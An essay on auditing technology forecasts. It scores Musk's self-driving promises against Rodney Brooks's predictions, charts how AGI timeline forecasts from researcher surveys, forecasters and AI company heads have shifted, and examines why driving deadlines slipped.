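While an event is pending, the cut-off score penalizes only optimism. After ten years without an arrival, someone who always says "one year away" has an average penalty of 4.05 years, someone who always says "five years away" has one of 1.25 years, and someone who says "never" has none. Pessimists can be penalized only on events that have arrived, so an auditor who wants to test both optimists and pessimists must score some pending events and some that have arrived.

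### Rules for optimists and skeptics alike

Public figures don't fill in ladders, so the auditor has to interpret their statements. The auditor should use the same rules for "next year" as for "not in my lifetime".

When a forecaster goes silent, their last forecast stands until they replace it, as on both sites. Repeating a date confirms the old forecast, much like clicking the "Reaffirm Prediction" button described in Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*. Once the forecast date has passed, the auditor can read the forecast as "any day now", the earliest date still possible. People who make their first forecast later have an easier task because they can see more evidence, so the auditor should report how much of the window each person covered and compare people only over the period they share. Metaculus concedes that averaging over time can lower the scores of people who are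 too busy to update, and has considered scoring everyone once, a tenth of the way through a question's life. For people who never agreed to keep their forecasts current, scoring the standing forecast on one fixed day a year is a reasonable compromise.

Good Judgment Open doesn't let users withdraw forecasts, because people would withdraw once they could see a bad score coming. Metaculus now lets users withdraw forecasts they no longer want to update. In a public record, a withdrawal should end the forecast from that day on, but the score for earlier days should stand. A withdrawal should count only if the speaker makes it explicitly. Tesla's coast-to-coast demonstration wasn't withdrawn when it stopped coming up, and Brooks didn't withdraw his 2032 date by using the label "hemming and hawing".

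The auditor voids a forecast if its condition fails, as Metaculus does with conditional questions. The auditor should void a forecast made "subject to regulatory approval" only if the company applied and the regulator refused or had not yet decided. A skeptic who says "not before 2040 without a breakthrough" must define "breakthrough" in advance, or the auditor should ignore the condition.

Before scoring, the auditor should publish one table that converts expressions of confidence into probabilities, and use it for every forecaster. Reading "probably" as 70% and "certain" as 99% is arbitrary, so it helps to score the records again with different numbers. If the ranking changes, the records are too vague to rank the forecasters.

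A forecaster who makes a "no earlier than" claim, such as "not before 2032", gives a low probability to every rung of the ladder before 2032 and makes no claim about later ones. A forecaster who says "by the end of 2019" gives a high probability to the 2019 rung and every later one, and makes no claim about earlier ones. The auditor should score each claim only on the rungs it covers. An optimist then loses no points for an early arrival, and a skeptic loses none for a late one. To get credit for precision, either must give a median date.

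Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average by choosing easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even when they know the probability exactly. Skeptics can do this by predicting that outlandish things won't happen soon. The auditor should choose the events and report each score next to a naive forecaster's score on the same event, to show how hard the event was to predict.

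### A scorecard for Musk and Brooks

The scorecard applies these rules to one event for each forecaster. For Musk, it is a car that drives its owner without supervision, which has not happened yet. For Brooks, it is a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city. He expected this no earlier than 2032, but it arrived in June 2024, going by the date used earlier for San Francisco. The window runs from 1 July 2018 to 1 July 2026. The scorecard scores each forecaster's standing forecast every July from 2018 to 2025 and cuts off the CRPS at the end of the window. July suits Musk's record because he usually promises something by the end of a year and gives a new date early in the next.

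| 1 July | Musk's standing date | Where it comes from | Cost by 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | End of 2019 | March 2018, essentially all driving | 6.5 years |
| 2019 | End of 2020 | April 2019, a million robotaxis | 5.5 years |
| 2020 | End of 2020 | The same forecast | 5.5 years |
| 2021 | End of 2021 | January 2021, more reliable than a human | 4.5 years |
| 2022 | End of 2022 | April 2022, cameras and neural networks matching human ability | 3.5 years |
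| 2023 | End of 2023 | May 2023, full autonomy | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | "Any day now" | The 2023 date had passed | 2.0 years |
| 2025 | End of 2026 | April 2025, millions of autonomous Teslas | 0 |

The penalties total 30 years, an average of 3.75 per scoring day. A defender of Musk could object that the 2021 and 2022 forecasts were about something less than full autonomy. Leaving them out would raise the average to 3.9, because the expired 2020 date would count as "any day now" in both years. If the record is missing a forecast in which Musk gave the end of 2024 as the date, including it would lower his average by less than 0.1.

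Brooks never changed his date. On each of the six scoring days before the service arrived, his forecast gave it no chance of arriving before the cut-off, so each day adds a penalty of the two years from June 2024 to July 2026. The two scoring days after it arrived add nothing, so his total penalty is 12 years, or 1.5 years per scoring day.

The naive forecasters say "one year away" or "five years away" every July. Five years was a common horizon in the industry before 2018.

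| | Elon Musk | Rodney Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A car that drives its owner unsupervised | Driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in a major US city |
| Status on 1 July 2026 | Pending | Arrived June 2024 |
| Window covered | All eight scoring days | All eight scoring days |
| Dates given | Six, from the end of 2019 to the end of 2026 | One, not before 2032 |
| Hits and misses | No hits, five misses, one open | No hits, one miss |
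| Last forecast alone | No cost yet | About 7.5 years too late |
| Forecast of July 2018 alone, with cut-off | 6.5 years | 2.0 years |
| **Average cost of the standing forecast** | **3.75 years** | **1.5 years** |
| Naive forecaster, "one year away" | 3.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Naive forecaster, "five years away" | 0.75 years | 1.0 years |
| Average cost if every claim was only 70% sure | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
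| Voided for a failed condition | None | None |

The 70% row puts the other 30% after the cut-off for Musk and on an immediate arrival for Brooks.

Musk did worse than both naive forecasters, while Brooks did better than the one who always said "one year away" but worse than the one who always said "five". The cut-off makes Brooks's score look better than it should, because it counts only two of the roughly 7.5 years by which his forecast was too late. But counting all of them now, while counting Musk's error only up to July 2026, would repeat the mistake that Rindt and colleagues found.

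The scores also depend heavily on which events are chosen. Brooks made three other predictions about driverless taxis, and none has earned him a penalty so far, if Phoenix's suburbs don't count as a major city. Averaging all four would cut his penalty to about 0.4 years. A broader scorecard would also include Musk's successes, such as the start of Cybercab production. This one covers only one event for each man, which isn't enough to show who is the better forecaster.

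Musk's and Brooks's averages will both rise on the next scoring day, 1 July 2027. Even if Tesla brings unsupervised driving to customers' cars on 30 June 2027, the last day of its current target, Musk's average will be about 4.2 years, because his older forecasts will have missed by another year. Brooks's average will be 2.0 years.

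## How forecasts of transformative AI have moved

Most forecasts of transformative AI are for years still ahead, so an auditor can't yet mark them as hits or misses. But some forecasters have revised their dates often enough for an auditor to plot the changes on a slip chart, as long as each line uses one definition of the event. Definitions vary even more here than for cars. Some forecasters mean a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person, and some mean one that can do all office work. Others say only "human-level AI" or *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can.

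### Always twenty years away

According to an old folk theorem, human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which would be a rolling horizon. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer of a group of experts. When a forecaster had dated only partial or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, so the database mixes several events.

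Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar cluster. The pair also found little sign that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

Armstrong and Sotala wrongly reported that experts and non-experts had almost identical horizons. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise and that they had instead used a column recording how each forecaster justified the prediction. As a result, some forecasters, including Rodney Brooks, appeared both as experts and as non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title. When Armstrong recounted by occupation, 54% of the dates from AGI researchers were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

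The cluster alone doesn't establish a rolling horizon, but a cleaned version of the database by AI Impacts (2015), the research group where Grace works, provides better evidence. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon was 0.13, so later forecasters were, on average, no closer to their dates than earlier ones. The median predicted date was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for those made since. As a group, the forecasters had a slip rate of about 1. AI Impacts cautions that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little room for the horizon to change.

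This slip rate comes from a changing group of forecasters, so it can't show that any one person moved a date. The group also leaned toward optimists. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents to a 1973 survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie thought human-level AI would take 50 years or more. Under Armstrong's rules, a survey like that counts as one prediction, the same as a single enthusiast's forecast.

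A horizon this long is also much easier to defend than Musk's. If someone had given even odds of human-level AI within the next 20 years, and kept doing so from 1950 to 2012, their forecasts would have implied about a 12% chance of going those 62 years without it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace's team has asked AI researchers the same question in several years, which makes the answers easier to compare over time. It asks when *high-level machine intelligence* will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them. The team tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

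| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals, of whom 1,714 answered this question | 2047 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey round, which 21% of the invited researchers answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the later dates and recalculates the earlier ones. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date moved one year earlier, a slip rate of about −0.2. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, a slip rate of −13. The only similar shift in the driving record is Musk's in 2015, when his date for full autonomy moved about six years earlier in little more than a year.

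The arrival formula is not useful for a jump like that. In late 2023 the horizon was about 24 years. With a slip rate of −13, the formula divides that horizon by 1 − (−13) = 14 and gives an arrival in mid-2025. The slip rate since 2016 is −2, which gives an arrival in about 2031 instead.

The jump seems to reflect a real change of opinion, since Grace and colleagues found that inviting authors from more conferences and journals made no notable difference. But the date depends heavily on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and their 50% point was 34 years away. The published date combines the two with equal weight.

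Another group of respondents dated the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their 50% date was 2116, down from 2164 the year before, but still about 70 years later than the first group's date for what sounds like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, so the direction in which the forecasts moved is more trustworthy than either date.

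Following the same people over time can reverse the result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that defined the event as machines doing "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. The full sample's forecast was 2060, close to the answers from 2016 and 2022. But among the few respondents who had also answered in 2016, the date slipped from 2062 to 2076, or almost five years for each year that passed. The group was so small that the change wasn't statistically significant.

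An auditor shouldn't extend the line with other polls. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% date of around 2040 to 2050 from an earlier poll. If that poll were joined to the 2016 survey, the date would slip by more than ten years, but the poll's respondents included people at AGI conferences, who tend to give early dates.

A newer panel gives a later date for what looks like an easier event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts polled in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human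 labor. The experts' median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Once the other 20% is included, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived falls between 2050 and 2065.

The institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agrees that it exists. This unusual criterion is clear, but it makes the date depend partly on how quickly experts change their minds. The panel has forecast a date for AGI only once, so its slip rate can't be calculated yet.

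Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace's *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon". The available results therefore end in 2023, before most of the progress that led other forecasters to move their dates.

### Two forecasters who publish their revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, after he left OpenAI in 2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by his colleague Eli Lifland, lists both men's past median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two rows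 of the table come from the group's later updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
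| November 2026 | Team gives 35% to 65% by the end of 2027 | The same |

The early rows are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess at what he would have said, based on the 30% chance he gave on Metaculus to a similar event by 2040. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", and his 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Lifland lists all of these as forecasts of AGI.

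Several newspapers made a different mistake when they reported in the winter of 2025–26 that the group had postponed its forecast. They compared a new median with the 2027 in the scenario's title, which was the old *mode*, the single most likely year. The old medians were later. For Kokotajlo, the newspapers' comparison gives a slippage of about three and a half years, but his median moved by about two and a half.

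Even so, the dates moved later. Kokotajlo's slip rate was about 3.4 from January 2025 to January 2026, and Lifland's was above 4 from April 2025 to January 2026. Kokotajlo said he first postponed his date mainly because of an argument, which Lifland had helped develop, about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. Lifland postponed his date in July after the group corrected its model, and again in November when a new model gave later results.

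Both men moved their dates earlier within three months of January 2026, when a critic using the arrival formula would have concluded that AGI was never coming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster progress in coding than expected. The group relies on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the time horizon he considered necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one.

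The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Each of them now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of one by the end of 2028.

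Kokotajlo's date has hardly changed overall since *AI 2027* came out. It was 2028 in April 2025, and the team's November 2026 range is centered near the start of 2028. In between, his date moved two and a half years later and then back. His forecast horizon shrank from about three years to little more than one over the same period.

Such swings may be reasonable. If Kokotajlo's medians can stand in for averages, the squares of his moves since January 2025, measured in years, add up to about 8. Under Augenblick and Rabin's rule, anyone who started with a standard deviation of about three years or more could expect that much movement, and the group has always said it was highly uncertain.

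The order of the moves is slightly more suspicious. Kokotajlo postponed his date four times in a row, then moved it earlier three times, counting a small revision in August 2026. A fair coin tossed seven times would switch sides at most once about 11% of the time. That is weak evidence, but it fits a complaint by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he wrote that many of the November updates looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. In Nordhaus's terms, he was calling their forecasts inefficient. Mowshowitz himself gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

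Another way to measure the group's slippage is to compare actual progress with the scenario's schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%. If each year brings a fraction *p* of the scheduled progress, and the forecaster assumes the remaining progress will happen at the scheduled pace, the predicted date moves back by 1 − *p* years per year. A pace of 65% means a slip rate of 0.35, and 75% means 0.25. By this measure the scenario was too fast, but its predicted date still got closer each year.

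The newest forecasts are hard to audit for two reasons. In August the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so an auditor will have to void them if governments or companies deliberately slow development, as the group is urging them to do. The group also defines the arrival of its superhuman researcher as, roughly, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up a team of AI ones, a preference no outsider can observe.

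### Metaculus and other forecasters

Metaculus users have been forecasting when general AI will arrive for years, on more than one question. In December 2025, about 1,700 of them forecast "weakly general AI" for October 2027. Another question, on human–machine intelligence parity, uses a different criterion, and Lifland notes that it might resolve before AGI, as he defines it, arrives. An auditor who compared an early date from one question with a late date from the other would measure the difference between two definitions.

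FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots forecasts from the Metaculus community and 14 other forecasters, using roughly comparable definitions. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several others moved theirs later, and only one person in the chart moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The chart rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so it shows the direction of the changes better than their speed.

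These forecasters watch one another, as carmakers did in 2016, so a dozen revisions in the same direction may amount to two or three independent ones. FutureSearch's writer felt that he could predict the direction of his own next revision, which is the problem Nordhaus described.

A news headline can make such changes look larger. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that, according to experts, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This belongs in the record as a possibility, without a median date, because someone who gives 2027 a 10% chance could say the same thing.

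### Company heads

The heads of AI companies have mostly named dates in passing, as Musk did for cars. Coded in the same way, the best-known statements look like this:

| Said | Speaker and event | Target date | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2020, newspaper interview | Musk: AI vastly smarter than humans | Jul 2025 | "I think" | Missed, by his own later dates |
| Mar 2024, post on X | Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Missed, by his own later date |
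| Mar 2024, same post | Musk: AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | "Probably" | Open |
| Jan 2025 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI surpasses human intelligence | End of 2027 | "Could" | Open |
| By Apr 2025 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: AGI | Apr 2030 at the latest | Varies | Open |
| Jan 2026, Davos | Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026 | Open |
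| Jan 2026, Davos | Musk: AI smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 | "Probably" | Open |

Amodei's date comes from a headline, and the joint entry comes from a summary by Kokotajlo and colleagues, so an auditor would want to see the original wording before scoring either.

Musk's forecast of AI "smarter than any human" has no resolution criterion, so if an AI proved theorems that no mathematician could, an admirer could claim he was right. But in January 2026 he was still predicting such an AI, implicitly conceding that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2025. His date had moved by one to two years in a little under two years, a slip rate of about 0.5 to 1.1. His date for AI smarter than everyone combined moved by the same amount. Both ranges include his rate of about 0.9 for cars, but two forecasts per event are too few to show that he has the same habit with AI.

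Amodei also moved his date later in 2025, according to FutureSearch.

### Which dates roll, recede or move closer

In the table, a series *rolls* if its slip rate is near 1. It *recedes* if the rate is clearly above 1, which means the horizon is growing, and *moves closer* if the horizon is shrinking.

| Series | Period | Slip rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public predictions of human-level AI | 1950 to about 2012 | About 1, across different people | Rolls |
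| Researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2016 to 2022 | −0.2 | Moves closer |
| The same | 2022 to 2023 | −13 | Moves closer |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | Jan 2025 to Jan 2026 | 3.4 | Recedes |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | Jan to Nov 2026 | About −4 | Moves closer |
| Lifland, AGI | Apr 2025 to Jan 2026 | Above 4 | Recedes |
| Lifland, AGI | Jan to Nov 2026 | About −9 | Moves closer |
| Musk, AI smarter than any human | Mar 2024 to Jan 2026 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Too short and too loosely defined |
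| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AGI | 2026 only | None | Too short |

The rates for November 2026 assume that both men's medians are at the start of 2028, and they don't account for the new condition about deliberate slowdowns.

Musk's forecasts for cars slipped steadily, but the recent AI forecasts have moved both earlier and later, so the rate of change in one year is a poor guide to the next. Their longer-term changes also differ. The surveyed researchers' date moved 13 years earlier after 2022, and Lifland's has moved more than 20 years earlier since then. Kokotajlo already expected AGI in 2027 at the end of 2022, and his date is now slightly later. A forecaster's horizon can shrink and the date can still be wrong, as Musk's was for his coast-to-coast drive.

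### Forecasts that were too slow

Nearly all the failed driving forecasts were too early. In AI, forecasters have repeatedly been too late, especially on mathematics:

| Milestone | When forecast | Predicted date | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH, a test made of competition problems | 2021 | 2025 | June 2022 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2030 (specialists), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
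| Median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2024 |
| Theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | November 2026 at the latest |
| A famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | November 2026 |

Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, and the error led him to move his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that produced the olympiad forecasts. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), summarizing a later review of such forecasts, notes that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress between 2022 and 2025.

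FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded to a survey that asked them to predict the best AI score on it at the end of 2025. The survey opened on 30 November 2024. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which was higher than the median prediction submitted by then for the end of 2025.

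The last two rows come from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which forecast that AI would prove publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a Millennium Prize problem in 27. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came in November 2026, about 24 years before the predicted date. Any journal would publish that proof, so it would also meet the easier milestone. Strictly, whether it counts for either milestone depends on how much of the work the AI did, because respondents were asked what AI could do. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict, because solving it required a new insight and not just more work.

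Forecasts made only months ahead can also become outdated quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in the spring of 2026, the longest task that any AI could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

Forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would match them at forecasting. The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, ten professionals and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*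 (2026).

This list has the same selection problem as a list of Musk's failures, because people remember the forecasts that AI beat. The late-2024 survey is a fairer test, since its questions were fixed in advance. The respondents' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. *AI 2027*, which also made its predictions in advance, predicted faster progress than occurred.

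Benchmark results that beat forecasts are also weaker evidence about AGI than they seem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups expected test scores to rise at a similar pace, but they disagreed about what high scores would lead to.

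The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks high benchmark scores lead to much less in practice than forecasts of imminent transformative AI assume. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with internal OpenAI and Google data on the work their staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and he found the gap was growing. METR's latest results don't settle the dispute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and that they "are getting harder to measure".

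## Why driving deadlines slipped, and which causes apply to transformative AI

Self-driving forecasts were almost always too early, while AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Whether the driving delays are a reason to push back AI dates depends on what caused them and whether AI development has the same problem. Engineers, investors and critics have blamed rare situations on the road, poor planning, money, and regulators' reactions to accidents. Each explains some of the misses.

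### Rare situations

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy took what he calls a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars, and he thought the product was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when failure has serious consequences, it is easy to build a demonstration but hard to build a product. He called the work of getting from one to the other a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and in his experience each extra nine takes the same amount of work.

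Suppose a car fails on one in ten trips of ten miles, or once every 100 miles. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero et al., 2021) estimates that human drivers in the US crash about five times per million miles, or once every 200,000 miles. To match that, the car has to fail 2,000 times less often, which takes 3.3 more nines of reliability, where each nine is a tenfold drop in failures. Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, 3.3 nines would take about five and a half to eight years.

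A forecaster who watches the failures fall could easily expect a much shorter wait. If the car goes from ten failures per 100 trips to one in two years, a straight line through those two points reaches zero less than three months later. But the car would still fail more than 100 times as often as a human driver. After two more years, it would be down to one failure in 1,000 trips and seem just as close to finished. An honest forecaster could therefore keep predicting for years that the car was a few months from finished.

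Jain and colleagues, who worked at Lyft's self-driving unit, argued that self-driving was, in the words of their subtitle, "always 5 years away" because of how companies built the cars. Engineers wrote rules for how a car should plan its path, so every unusual situation needed new rules, and adjusting to a new city could take person-years. Simulations didn't help much because they used recorded traffic, which couldn't react to the test car. If the test car drove more slowly than the car in the original recording, a recorded car behind might run into it. Companies therefore had to test each change on real roads, which took days or weeks, and expensive sensors kept their fleets small.

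They proposed training the whole system on recordings of human driving from cheap sensors, probably hundreds of millions of miles' worth. Their account of rare events has proved more accurate than their prediction about which approach would scale. Waymo kept its expensive sensors and detailed maps and still reached 14 cities first.

Even if a self-driving car is safe enough, proving it takes a long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, and a fleet with exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour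 would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A company needs a large fleet to collect that evidence quickly, but it can't responsibly deploy one without the evidence. The problem shrinks as a service grows. Waymo drove about 33 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would cover RAND's distance in just over two years.

Some AI work has the same problem. Karpathy says this is true of production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, but not of casual programs that people make for themselves. Patel adds that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that an AI coding around the clock would do seven years' worth of work much faster. So an AI as reliable as a careful person could still cause serious failures often.

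The half-life model of AI agents, which assumes a constant hazard rate, gives a rough estimate of how long each additional nine of reliability takes. For an agent's success rate on a given task to rise from 90% to 99%, its time horizon must become about ten and a half times as long, which is about 3.4 doublings. That takes about 14 months with the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in early 2026, and about 19 months with his earlier figure of five and a half months. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months per nine. Neither the constant hazard rate nor the doubling time is certain to last, but these figures suggest that AI also has to improve one nine at a time, and that it does so somewhat faster than cars did.

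### Planning from the inside

People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55, and fewer than a third finished by the day they had named. They seem to have pictured the steps ahead instead of asking how long earlier assignments had taken.

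Reference-class forecasting is the usual correction. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, measures how far they overran, and adjusts the new estimate by that amount. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI applied this method to project budgets for Britain's Department for Transport. Based on past rail projects, they advised adding 40% to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance.

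For driving, a similar ratio for time is the actual wait divided by the promised one. Sergey Brin said people would experience a driverless car in five years, and it took eight if the Phoenix service counts, a factor of 1.6. General Motors promised a robotaxi service in about two years, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides after 4.6, a factor of 2.2. Musk said complete autonomy would take two years, and 11 have passed without it, a factor of at least 5.5. The factor was smallest for service in a single district and largest for a car that can go anywhere.

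The planning fallacy can't explain every miss, though. Buehler and his colleagues found it in people's predictions about their own work, while people predicting when someone else would finish tended to overestimate the time needed. The public was too optimistic about self-driving cars despite having no part in building them.

Heads of AI companies are predicting their own projects, so they are exposed to the same error. Most respondents to surveys of AI researchers are not predicting their own projects, and the dates they give have often been too late. They predicted that AI would take 27 years to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, and it took three, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was about 0.1. Doubling that forecast to match the delays in self-driving would have made it much worse.

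Driving is also only one technology, and its missed deadlines were not independent or randomly chosen. A proper reference class for AI would include other technologies, some of which arrived early, and AI's own milestones. Karpathy gives another example of change coming more slowly than predicted. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, but their numbers were still growing in 2025, because reading images is only part of a messy job.

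### Money

An early date can attract investors and customers. When Patel asked whether companies were building too many AI data centers, Karpathy said that many of the very short AI timelines he reads come down to "fundraising" and turning attention into money. Tesla had an extra reason to name early dates because it was selling the software in advance. *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (Graf, 2024) reported that customers paid thousands of dollars for a product called Full Self-Driving that needs constant supervision.

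Investors took this explanation to court, accusing Musk and Tesla of misleading them between 2019 and 2023 about how safe and capable the technology was and when it would be ready. A federal court in California dismissed the suit on 30 September 2024. The judge found that only some of Musk's statements about safety and progress, including "absurdly safe" and "superhuman", were "corporate puffery", which means boasts too vague for an investor to rely on, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a newsletter that also covers the Tesla case. People often summarize the ruling as if it applied that term to his promises in general.

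The judge treated the dates differently because Musk's timelines fell under the US safe harbor for forward-looking statements. This rule protects a company if it gives a meaningful warning alongside its forecast, or if investors can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. According to Goodwin, anonymous witnesses for the investors said that people in Tesla's Autopilot department knew Musk's claims were "exaggerations", but the judge found this too vague.

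The investors appealed, arguing that Musk clearly needed a high share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*). They lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The three judges wrote that at least four of the eight disputed timeline statements were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. They added that a financial motive was not enough to show intent, and that Musk had sold his shares after the corrective news came out. The judges also noted that Tesla had told California regulators Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". If he was, the march of nines explains his error at least as well as greed does.

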